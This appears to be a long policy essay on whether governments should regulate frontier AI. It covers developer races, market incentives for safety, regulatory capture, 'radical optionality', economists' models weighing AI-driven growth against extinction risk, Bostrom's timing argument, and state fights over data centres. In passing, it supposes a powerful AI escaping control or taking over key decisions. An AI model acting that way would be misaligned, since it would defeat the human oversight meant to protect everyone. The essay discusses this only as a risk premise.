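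The effect of openness on a race may depend on what is shared. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know each other's abilities, while Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the common pace if all of them published their research findings at once. Both can be right, because learning that a rival is close is a reason to hurry, and having the rival's discoveries removes that reason. Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden abilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is cheating. So disclosing abilities might speed up a race and still be necessary for any agreement to end it.

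Real developers are less single-minded than the ones in these models. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, although it could surely have sold it widely. A company can resist competitive pressure, but leaving the matter to companies means relying on all of them to resist it.

### Can the market keep developers careful?

Developers also have commercial reasons to be careful. Customers avoid products that embarrass them, and a reader of Hyperdimensional adds that investors and insurers should offer better terms to labs that are safe and have a reputation for it.

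*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses how much safety investment such incentives produce. It considers a company that supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can pay to make its own chatbot safer, and the supplier can make the underlying model safer for all of them. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it receives only part of the value it creates when it bargains with each agency separately instead of with the whole group, which would be willing to pay more.

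So the market does produce safety, but least reliably at the company that makes the model, which is where safety governance is mostly focused. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, where there is reason to expect the market to do worse. A travel agency will pay for fewer mistakes because its own customers suffer from them, but it gains nothing when the model refuses to help a stranger grow a pathogen. Insurers have no past losses of this kind to base prices on, and a policy pays only up to a limit. Market discipline is therefore a good reply to the claim that developers neglect ordinary failures, but a poor reply to the claim that they take too much risk with everyone else's lives.

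### Harm that nobody can undo

For a long time people made technology safe by learning from accidents. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, recalls that the first cars had no seat belts and that many X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation from using the machines without shielding. In each field people found the causes of the accidents and fixed them. Crawford considers this method reliable, with the drawback that people had to die before the dangers were fixed.

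The method works if each accident is small enough to survive and slow enough to stop. Court damages can't compensate people who have been killed. A carmaker can recall a car, but nobody can recall an engineered virus after its release, or a set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) after thieves have copied it.

In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Matthew Barnett denies that this sets AI apart. He argues that major technologies have always destroyed what people thought of as the world. The spread of farming brought wars and slavery and wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures, whose members lost everything that mattered to them. Life went on, and most of us are glad that farming spread. Barnett expects people and AI to coexist peacefully, but thinks that even if they didn't, the lives of the AIs would have value of their own.

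The disagreement is more about what matters than about what might happen. Barnett agrees that violent AI would be a terrible tragedy, and his example supports the claim that some losses are permanent, since the hunter-gatherers never got their world back. A neutral observer thousands of years later might call that loss a good trade, but governments answer to people alive now, very few of whom would agree to be replaced by interesting successors.

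### Can governments help at an acceptable cost?

Barnett also argues that if AI can replace human labour, it will eventually drive nearly all economic growth, so pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880. One commenter replied that growth would still exceed 5% a year if AI stopped improving in 2027, because people would go on adapting it to uses such as robotics. Another answered that limiting the supply of chips, the best-known way to pause AI, would delay robotics too. Barnett's argument is a serious objection to a long halt, but most safety governance would not halt AI. A required safety test is more like an electrical wiring code, and electricity continued to spread in the United States after the country adopted a national code in 1897.

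Crawford goes further and counts safety as part of progress, an achievement just as wealth is. He is firmly in favour of technology, but he welcomes the modern practice of testing drugs and inspecting buildings before the public uses them. He worries about bad rules, and thinks an obsession with safety has stunted nuclear power and delayed lifesaving medical treatments. He would like companies to introduce AI as they have self-driving cars, cautiously and step by step.

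Regulators may not know enough to write good rules. Amodei argues that officials often lack the information they need to make complicated economic trade-offs, so their rules turn out both burdensome and ineffective. He calls this the Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, and says Anthropic has had the same problem with its voluntary safety framework. When the company fixes a list of requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. If a developer has this much trouble foreseeing the risks of its own models, a legislature is unlikely to do much better.

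*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of California's SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, apparently after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. Winter and Bullock recommend that legislatures leave the definition of which models a law covers to an agency that can update it quickly. They admit that this makes the rules less democratically accountable.

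Hayek's point is strongest where the relevant knowledge is spread among millions of buyers and sellers, as it is with prices. But a small team with the right skills can investigate whether a model can help someone make a virus, and governments have some of the necessary information that companies lack, such as intelligence about hostile groups. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against detailed rules about how to build AI than against tests for particular dangers.

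*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving much of the work to private bodies. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies, which would certify developers who opt in. Those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Officials would need to know less, but as Winter and Bullock observe, somebody in government must still be able to tell a competent certifier from a bad one. The proposal also gives up some of the legal liability that makes companies careful.

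Rules attract supporters with mixed motives. Crawford mentions the "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase from American bans on selling alcohol. Baptists supported the bans out of conviction, and bootleggers did so because the bans kept out legal competitors. A reader of Hyperdimensional counts Anthropic and other large laboratories among the bootleggers, arguing that the rules they want would in effect outlaw open models, which are cheaper and often good enough.

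The race models strengthen this worry, because in both of them fewer competitors usually means less danger. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% with three laboratories to 53% with two. A large company can therefore cite respectable theory when it asks for rules that would drive out its smaller rivals. Lighter duties for small developers, as in California's SB 53, reduce the problem, but they don't protect open models released by large companies. The risk of capture is a good reason to be suspicious of a proposed rule that would be expensive for others but not for its supporters.

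Governments can also abuse their powers. Winter and Bullock cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need these same powers in a real emergency, to cut an AI company out of supply chains or force it to change a model. Winter and Bullock therefore leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. Amodei would limit the power to block a release to his four named dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism. This limit would make the power harder to abuse, but the power would not cover dangers that nobody had foreseen.

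The fear of tyranny is most reasonable when the proposal is a permanent worldwide ban. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who thinks that enforcing one would take a world government, and that such a government would make lasting tyranny much more likely. A country doesn't need a global government to require tests before release.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. Faster software patching and earlier detection of disease outbreaks are useful whether or not an attacker used AI. These measures also address much of the worry about officials' ignorance, capture and abuse of power, because they don't give officials control over a model's release.

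Resilience takes time to build and requires advance warning. Much of the warning about Mythos Preview came from tests that Anthropic chose to run and publish, and another developer might have kept quiet. Resilience also works less well in biology, where Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Spending on resilience would reduce how much governance AI needs, but somebody would still have to examine the models.

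### Acting early or waiting

The Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei also cites, is that people find it hard to anticipate what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. Both sides can appeal to it. The choice between making rules early, with little knowledge, and making them late, when they will be weak, depends on which mistake would be easier to repair.

People who would rather wait to regulate AI think early mistakes are hard to repair. Crawford tells of a commentator in 1820s Britain who hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour, at a time when passengers couldn't yet travel by locomotive anywhere. Ball told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that early rules might lock in a poor arrangement and "bring about the world that we do not want". In the same interview, he put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years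 at 80–90%, so his caution doesn't come from doubting the technology. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His employer now has a stake in whether governments regulate early, though he held these views before he joined.

The case against waiting is that AI is progressing quickly. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling at its recent pace, it will grow about a hundredfold in the two years it could easily take to pass a law. Institutions are bad at anticipating growth like this. Winter and Bullock recall that the IEA predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. One of Ball's readers doubts that governments will do much about AI until a disaster forces them to. That may well be true, but it is a reason to prepare beforehand,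 because officials who start thinking about AI in the week after a disaster will probably write bad law.

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, try to escape the dilemma with a strategy they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate well later. The argument assumes that AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within ten years, and that nobody knows what form this will take. It also assumes that a technology with such military importance will come under some government oversight sooner or later, and that competent oversight takes years to build. Among the measures they want at once are these:

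- Developers report sensitive information about their models to the government and publish the rest, and auditors later check what they say.
- The law protects employees who report serious dangers, even where nobody has broken a law.
- The government gives CAISI, the US body that evaluates frontier models, more money and a wider mandate, and pays enough to hire experts.
- The government sets security standards to help developers prevent the theft of model weights.
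- Congress decides on a federal approach to a problem before it preempts state laws on the same subject.

Some of this would barely affect developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount. They argue that even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify the money many times over.

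Winter and Bullock move too quickly from enormous stakes to the conclusion that nearly any expense is justified. They themselves reject the argument that a possible infinite loss justifies strict precaution, partly because AI's benefits might be just as large. The proposal doesn't need this argument, because hiring experts and collecting reports cost little compared with the build-out and would be worth paying for on much more modest assumptions.

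When Bullock (2026) restated the idea in July, a reader of AI Frontiers replied that deciding when to use the powers governments have built up is a harder problem. Winter and Bullock expect that strong regulation could become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing, but people can look at the same events and disagree about whether that has happened. Winter and Bullock already knew about Mythos Preview when they advised against heavy regulation in April. Amodei, who had supported disclosure laws in 2025 for reasons much like theirs, treated Mythos as proof that disclosure was no longer enough. Yet even he thinks it is too early to design the controls, like those on nuclear material, that the most powerful systems might one day need.

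Winter and Bullock mention one remedy, a conditional rule that takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs. Choosing the trigger still requires judgement, but a legislature can choose it calmly, before it knows which company will set it off first.

### Where the disagreement lies

The main disagreement is over the last two premises: whether public bodies can reduce the danger without doing more damage than they prevent, and whether they should act before the harm is plain. Ball, Crawford, Amodei, and Winter and Bullock all accept that AI could do grave harm, and none of them thinks the market alone will deal with it, but they differ over how much to trust regulators and how soon regulators should act. Barnett's objection is unusual because it rests on a more basic view about what the future is for, which better regulators would not change.

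Narayanan and Kapoor do dispute the first premise in its extreme form. The size of the risk affects the rest of the argument even for people who accept that it is serious. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% will tolerate far more clumsy regulation to reduce it than someone who puts it at 0.1%. How much they should tolerate also depends on how much the regulation would slow growth.

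## How much risk the promised growth could justify

A government that slows AI to make it safer may give up some growth, and several economists have tried to calculate how much extra danger would be worth accepting to keep that growth. Their most important inputs are guesses, so no legislature should take its answer directly from their papers. But their models do show which assumptions the answer depends on, and the size of the economic boom matters less than one might expect.

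### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, built the simplest of these models. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, supposes that each year of running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* and carries a chance *d* of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run the AI and then stops. The model treats all the growth and danger as if they arrived at once, and survivors keep their new level of consumption for good:

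consumption = today's consumption × e^(*gT*)

chance of survival = e^(−*dT*)

Whether one more year is worthwhile depends on how much people value being alive. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI raises consumption by *g*, while the danger costs *d* × *v*. Society should carry on as long as the gain is larger, and stop when

*v* = *g* / *d*

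In the United States, *v* is about 6. Policymakers there value the life of a typical 40-year-old at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, which is about six times the roughly $40,000 that Jones gives for average annual consumption. As people get richer, *v* rises because they have a better life to lose and gain less from another dollar.

In Jones's main example, *g* is 10% and *d* is 1%, so society should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how much extra consumption improves life. Jones starts with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. *v* then rises by one whenever the natural logarithm of consumption does, so for *v* to rise by four, consumption has to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. At 10% a year this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4),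 or 67%, so society accepts a 33% chance of extinction to become about 55 times richer.

If *d* is 2% instead, the ratio *g*/*d* falls to 5. That is below 6, so in the model society should never turn the AI on. The choice between four decades of AI and none therefore depends on which value of *d* is used. Jones calls both values "completely made up", and no evidence available today could show which is closer to the truth.

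Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised a related problem in his *Discussion* of Jones's later work. Expected-value models treat an unknown probability as if it were known, like the odds on a roulette wheel. A more cautious rule is to choose whatever does best under the worst plausible probability. If 2% is plausible, following that rule means leaving the AI off. But the rule gives great influence to whoever holds the most pessimistic view that others still consider plausible, and someone in a debate about AI will always have a more pessimistic view.

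### What more money is worth

Logarithmic utility assumes that going from $40 million a year to $80 million improves a life as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. Economists can weaken this assumption by raising γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. The higher γ is, the less willing people are to gamble for more money. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. When γ is 2, each doubling of consumption does half as much good as the one before.

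This greatly reduces the risk people would accept. With γ at 2, the average American's life today scores 6 on the model's scale, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. People can therefore become at most a sixth better off, and they will not risk much for that. In the model, they stop the AI after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, they stop after 2.4 years, having run a risk of 2%.

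In a second model by Jones, AI carries a one-time risk when society adopts it, and consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. With γ at 2, people would accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and up to 7.1% for immediate infinite consumption. So once growth is fast, the promise of even faster growth justifies little additional risk. This weakens the abundance claim as an argument for taking chances, even if the forecasts behind it are right.

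The right value of γ is disputed. Lashkari points out that studies of how the value people place on their lives rises with income imply a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. A γ in that range implies even more willingness to take risks than logarithmic utility does. With γ at 1 or below, Jones's second model implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers higher values. The studies cover incomes that people have today, so they can't show whether life would keep improving at the same rate for someone 55 times richer than the average American. But the 4% figure rests on a judgement about extreme wealth, and some of the evidence supports a lower γ, which would justify more risk.

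### Longer lives

The acceptable risk changes again if AI also improves medicine. Jones's second model assumes that AI halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. (Both figures are simplifications.) The table gives the highest risk society would accept.

| Value of γ | First model: total risk before stopping | Second model: one-time risk for 10% growth | Second model: the same, if AI also halves mortality |
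|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the second model) | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The last column jumps because halving mortality lowers the rate at which Jones discounts the future. He discounts it by 1% a year for impatience and by another 1% because people die at that rate. Halving mortality cuts the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. People would then break even at a 25% chance of losing that future, since 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1. Extra consumption accounts for the few points above 25%. In this model, added years of life don't lose value as people get more of them, as money does, and it makes no difference to a person whether they die from cancer or AI.

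The best argument for accepting a large risk is about health. But even if AI will be good at medicine, the risk is justified only if people have to take it to get the cures. If specialised medical AI could halve mortality with little danger, the comparison would no longer favour building something riskier. Jones lists a focus on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research, among the possible ways to reduce the risk.

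The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting. In Jones's model, society either uses the AI or doesn't, though he acknowledges that it may be better to delay until the risk has fallen as far as it will go. Tom Houlden's extension of the model adds that option. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### How much to spend on safety

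In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build the AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. At the same $10 million value of life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over two decades, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year by Jones's rounding. The estimate counts only people alive now. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

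The 5% is the value of removing the risk completely. Real spending would remove only part of it, and nobody has measured how much. Jones assumes that unlimited spending could cut a 1% risk to 0.5%, and that spending one year's GDP would cut it to 0.75%. On these assumptions, the best amount to spend in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives between 5.9% and 29.5%. When Jones varied them all together in 10 million simulations, the average was 8.1%, but in a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, mostly because the risk was small or the spending didn't work.

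These recommendations look too high even on Jones's assumptions. Spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 a person, while lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth only $25,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million. The recommendations seem to be this high because the model counts ten years of sacrificed consumption as one. The simpler 5% calculation avoids this problem, but it gives the most that safety could be worth if the risk is 1%, not the amount a government should spend.

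In his slides from August 2025, Jones argues that a smaller sum, $100 billion or a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. That is about $300 for each American, so it would be worth paying if it lowered the risk from 1% to 0.997%. Nobody knows whether safety spending would reduce the risk even that much, but it seems a reasonable bet, and a government could start with less and check the results.

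There is no reliable total for what the world spends on AI safety now. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) claims that spending is less than a thousandth of Jones's figures. The highest figure it gives for the United States is $1.5 trillion a year, which would put actual spending below $1.5 billion. This pseudonymous forum post, written with AI's help, is weak evidence. Developers' own spending is also hard to classify, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. But even if actual spending were ten times higher, at $15 billion, it would be far below $100 billion and less than 2% of the $800 billion or more that five technology companies were expected to invest in 2026.

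Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses a slang term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. They consider a world in which AI takes over the main decisions from people, and expect an AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task to push growth towards 20–30% a year. Even so, they find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to lower the risk of extinction, and might refuse to build such an AI at all if the risk could not be brought to zero. As in Jones's work, the refusal depends on there being a limit to how much wealth can improve life. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in safety. A high willingness to pay isn't enough to show this, because more spending is justified only if it would reduce the risk.

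Governments have never valued protection from extinction as highly as these models imply they should. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimates that the United States halved a very small risk by spending about $3 billion on asteroid deflection. This implies that the government valued an American life at around $0.75 million over ten years, a tenth of Jones's equivalent figure. People may mind extinction less than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave others to pay for asteroid defence, since it protects everyone. The low valuation is evidence about what governments are likely to do, but it doesn't show that they are right. Chevalier notes that in 2025 Congress and the president were maintaining the asteroid budget while cutting spending on AI risk.

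### Could faster growth be safer?

In Jones's first model, society is perfectly safe once it stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question this, because a world that already has dangerous technology remains in danger indefinitely if it stops. Suppose the current stage of technology carries a 1% annual risk of catastrophe and will last 40 years, after which better defences make the world safe. The total risk is 33%. If technology advanced twice as fast, the stage would last 20 years and the total risk would be 18%. If technology stopped advancing, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

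Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that rich societies buy more safety, for the same reason that *v* rises in Jones's model. Risk might therefore rise as a country develops and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have. Faster growth would make the safer period arrive sooner.

All of this concerns "state risk", which comes from being at a certain level of technology, such as the yearly chance that somebody uses a known method to make a virus. "Transition risk" comes from developing something new. If the first powerful AI has a 10% chance of escaping control, building it sooner doesn't lower that chance, and hurrying may raise it. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to danger. That is true if the danger builds up over time, but going faster doesn't reduce danger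 that comes from the steps themselves, because all ten still have to be taken.

The argument for speed also requires defences to speed up as technology does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example in which safety measures improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. Speeding up technology enough then reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. AI has features of both cases. It finds software flaws faster than people install the fixes, and giving a laboratory more chips doesn't make courts and legislatures work faster. The build-out also speeds up AI in particular, whereas the result about faster growth assumes that all technologies speed up together.

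A rich society may also fail to buy the safety it can afford. One objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, was that countries afraid of being conquered will fund dangerous technology however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that the danger depends partly on market structure and institutions, which a model with a single wise planner leaves out.

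Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". If growth is already below that rate, slowing it further would reduce both wealth and safety. This is a good argument against stopping technology in general. It doesn't show that AI is advancing more slowly than the safest rate, and laboratories racing each other have no reason to settle on that rate.

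### The cost of delay to people alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, so it surprised some of his readers when he argued for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) fairly soon. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it immediately, with a chance *x* that it kills everyone, lengthens the average life if

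(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, it would be 33%.

The 97% applies to a choice between building now and never building. If people can instead wait while researchers make AI safer, Bostrom finds that the best delay depends on the starting risk and how fast research reduces it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats that rate as uncertain. Most of the best delays he calculates are under ten years. The longest occur when research reduces risk at a moderate rate, because fast research requires only a short wait and very slow research makes waiting of little use. He suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers would learn most once they had the real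 system to study.

Bostrom's models probably exaggerate the harm of short delays. They assume a constant death rate that gives people 40 more years of life on average, so 2.5% die each year. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. For a delay of a year or two, the models therefore overstate deaths about threefold, though the gap would narrow over a delay of several decades as people who are now young grew old.

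If we use the real death rate and ignore impatience and the better quality of life that AI might bring, a year's delay benefits people alive today if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three quarters of a percentage point. A well-used year might do that if the risk is 10%. If the risk is 0.4%, close to what superforecasters estimated in 2022, even eliminating it would not be enough. So someone who cares only about living people and expects AI to defeat ageing could still support a year of extra safety work, depending on how large they think the danger is and how useful the year would be.

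Bostrom also warns that a pause might fail. It could come too early and use up the public's patience, or move the work to less careful developers. Computer chips might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. But he notes that if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically, it might be sensible to postpone superintelligence by 50 years.

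### Who takes the risk and who decides

The risk worth accepting varies widely between people. Jones and Bostrom both observe that someone old, ill or poor has less to lose and more to gain from a gamble on AI than someone young and comfortable. In Jones's first model with γ at 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American has a *v* of 2.5 and would accept more than twice the yearly risk the average American would.

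But this assumes that the poor would receive their share of the gains. With *v* at 6 and a yearly risk of 1%, the gamble is worth starting only for people whose own consumption would grow by more than 6% a year. If the economy grew by 10% and nearly all the gains went to the owners of AI companies, most people would face the same danger as the owners for almost no reward. How a country distributes AI's gains therefore affects how much risk its citizens have reason to accept.

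Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and he stresses in a note to the forum version that a full answer would have to consider other important factors. A commenter complained that the paper's most quotable sentences, such as the comparison with surgery, omit this qualification. A reply pointed out that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

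Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that giving future people full weight would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk, which democratic governments can't demand. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to people alive now, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

In Jones's second model, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as one would expect. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation enjoys the longer lives. This odd result comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If waiting ten years would bring the same medicine with less danger, later generations would lose almost nothing by the delay and would be more likely to exist.

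The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. Unlike a surgeon whose patient has consented, a company that launches superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who said no. He argues in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would refuse to accept a substantial chance of dying in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, and that many care about descendants, whom Bostrom's calculation omits.

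Häggström accepts that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Even that would be very hard to obtain, and a refusal would also bind people who disagree, such as a dying patient who would gladly take the chance. Legislatures often have to impose risks on people who object, as when they set speed limits, but voters can remove legislators who choose badly, which they cannot do to a developer that makes the choice alone.

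## Whether safety rules and the build-out get in each other's way

A legislature can seek less risk from AI without accepting fewer data centres. Rules on building data centres cover permits, grid connections, water and electricity prices. Rules on AI models cover what developers must do, such as testing for dangerous abilities or disclosing how they handle risks. Although people often call both "AI regulation", a government can loosen one set and tighten the other.

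New York has rules on both data centre construction and frontier models, and the state could repeal either without changing how the other works. In July 2026 its governor paused permits for large new data centres. Its frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, applies even to a model that a company trains in Texas and offers to New Yorkers.

### How the abundance movement divides over AI

*From Paralysis to Progress* extends the abundance movement's case against procedure to rules on AI models. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, wrote the essay in 2025, while Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws. He observes that procedures favour whoever has the most time and the strongest feelings. Zoning hearings, for example, draw homeowners but not the families who would live in the new flats. Agencies often lack the staff to run the procedures well, and the uncertainty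 puts people off applying. Frazier sees the same pattern in the audits that the RAISE Act then proposed, in the reporting duties of Colorado's AI Act, and in a Vermont proposal for a new AI agency. He expects that these measures, though each looks modest, would together drive small developers to give up, move away or sell to larger ones. He would prefer rules that set measurable outcomes and let developers decide how to meet them, under a federal framework that could override conflicting state laws.

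The zoning comparison fits frontier models badly. Zoning hearings leave out the people who would gain from new building, whereas a company's decision to release a dangerous model leaves out, among others, strangers it might harm, and a required test is partly for their benefit. A regulator also can't wait to measure the outcome when the outcome is an epidemic, so somebody has to test the model earlier, for example to see whether it gives useful help with a pathogen. Frazier is more persuasive about accumulating rules, since fifty different state audits would cost a great deal and add little safety after the first few.

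In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, James Pethokoukis (2026), who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, treats AI safety rules and rules on building data centres as parts of one fight. He thinks that ordinary opponents of a data centre worry about power, land and water, but that professional activists use data centres as a "vector" to attack AI itself. He accuses the AI safety establishment of "printing the permission slips". He may be right about some activists, but their motives are not evidence of whether a particular safety test is worth having. Some people who want safety tests also want data centres built faster.

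Anthropic is the clearest case of a company asking for both faster construction and safety rules. In *Build AI in America* (2025), it asked the federal government to let companies build on federal land, which would avoid state and local zoning, and to shorten environmental reviews. New power plants typically wait four to six years for a grid connection, and Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has since asked for binding safety tests as well. Anthropic stands to gain from faster construction, and perhaps from tests that its rivals would find harder to pass. But the two requests are consistent, because reviewing whether a gas turbine will pollute the air doesn't help anyone decide whether a model can help make a virus.

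Critics on the left think that the abundance movement's arguments mainly serve large companies. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* points out that technology companies are building data centres very quickly, so procedure doesn't stop everyone from building, and that neighbours rely on the same hearings and lawsuits that the movement wants to limit. Its example is Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI started a data centre without going through the permitting process. More than a dozen local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, and some city council members knew nothing about the project. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, adds that looser environmental rules would help fossil-fuel companies sell power to data centres while the public faced higher bills and dirtier air.

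Someone can accept all of this without having an opinion about testing models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants stricter rules for both data centres and AI. It wants Congress to pause new data centres temporarily and leave states free to regulate AI. But it stresses the harms that bosses, landlords and corporations do to workers and tenants with AI, and most of the rules it wants would do little about catastrophic risk.

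The abundance movement has no settled view on AI. The New Republic reports that the host of the movement's 2025 conference recalled answering a question about its position on AI with "We want nothing to do with that." Yet Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organising group, lists AI among its five core policy areas. The magazine blames money from Silicon Valley for the movement's enthusiasm. That funding is a reason for suspicion, but one of the funders the magazine names, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has also paid for a good deal of AI safety research.

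### The fight over data centres

The Trump administration wants data centres built quickly, and it saw no conflict between that goal and examining AI models for risks. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster permits and recommended that CAISI work with developers to examine frontier models for national security risks. An executive order issued with the plan speeds up federal permits and, as the AI Now Institute notes, tells the commerce secretary to arrange financial support for qualifying projects.

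The administration's answer to complaints about electricity bills is voluntary. Companies that sign the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* promise to do five things:

- Build, bring or buy the new power supply they need, and pay its full cost.
- Pay for the grid upgrades that their data centres require.
- Pay for that power and equipment whether or not they use it.
- Hire and train local workers.
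- Help keep the grid reliable, for instance by lending backup generators during shortages.

Seven AI companies signed Trump's ratepayer pledge in March 2026. In July, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*, 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data-centre developers and 23 governors, all Republicans, joined them. The pledge does not address what AI models can do. It is not binding, and state commissions would have to enforce any protections for customers. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill on the same subject, but the Missoula Current reports that it would only require state regulators to consider adopting standards.

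State legislators have turned against the data centre industry in the past year. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, written for an environmental justice group, Bernard (2026) reviewed 473 state bills. Only 11% offered data centres new or larger incentives, down from 32% in his previous review. By the end of July, 47 of the bills had passed, of which 16 imposed new regulations and nine cut incentives. Bernard found that dislike of AI motivates some local activists but is "almost entirely absent" from the bills, which treat a data centre as a large building that uses a lot of power.

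Local opposition has had more effect. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. Many of these may still go ahead. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same period, according to Fortune (2026). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) explains that most of these pauses are meant to give officials time to write standards. It adds that companies find hundreds of local governments harder to lobby than a few statehouses.

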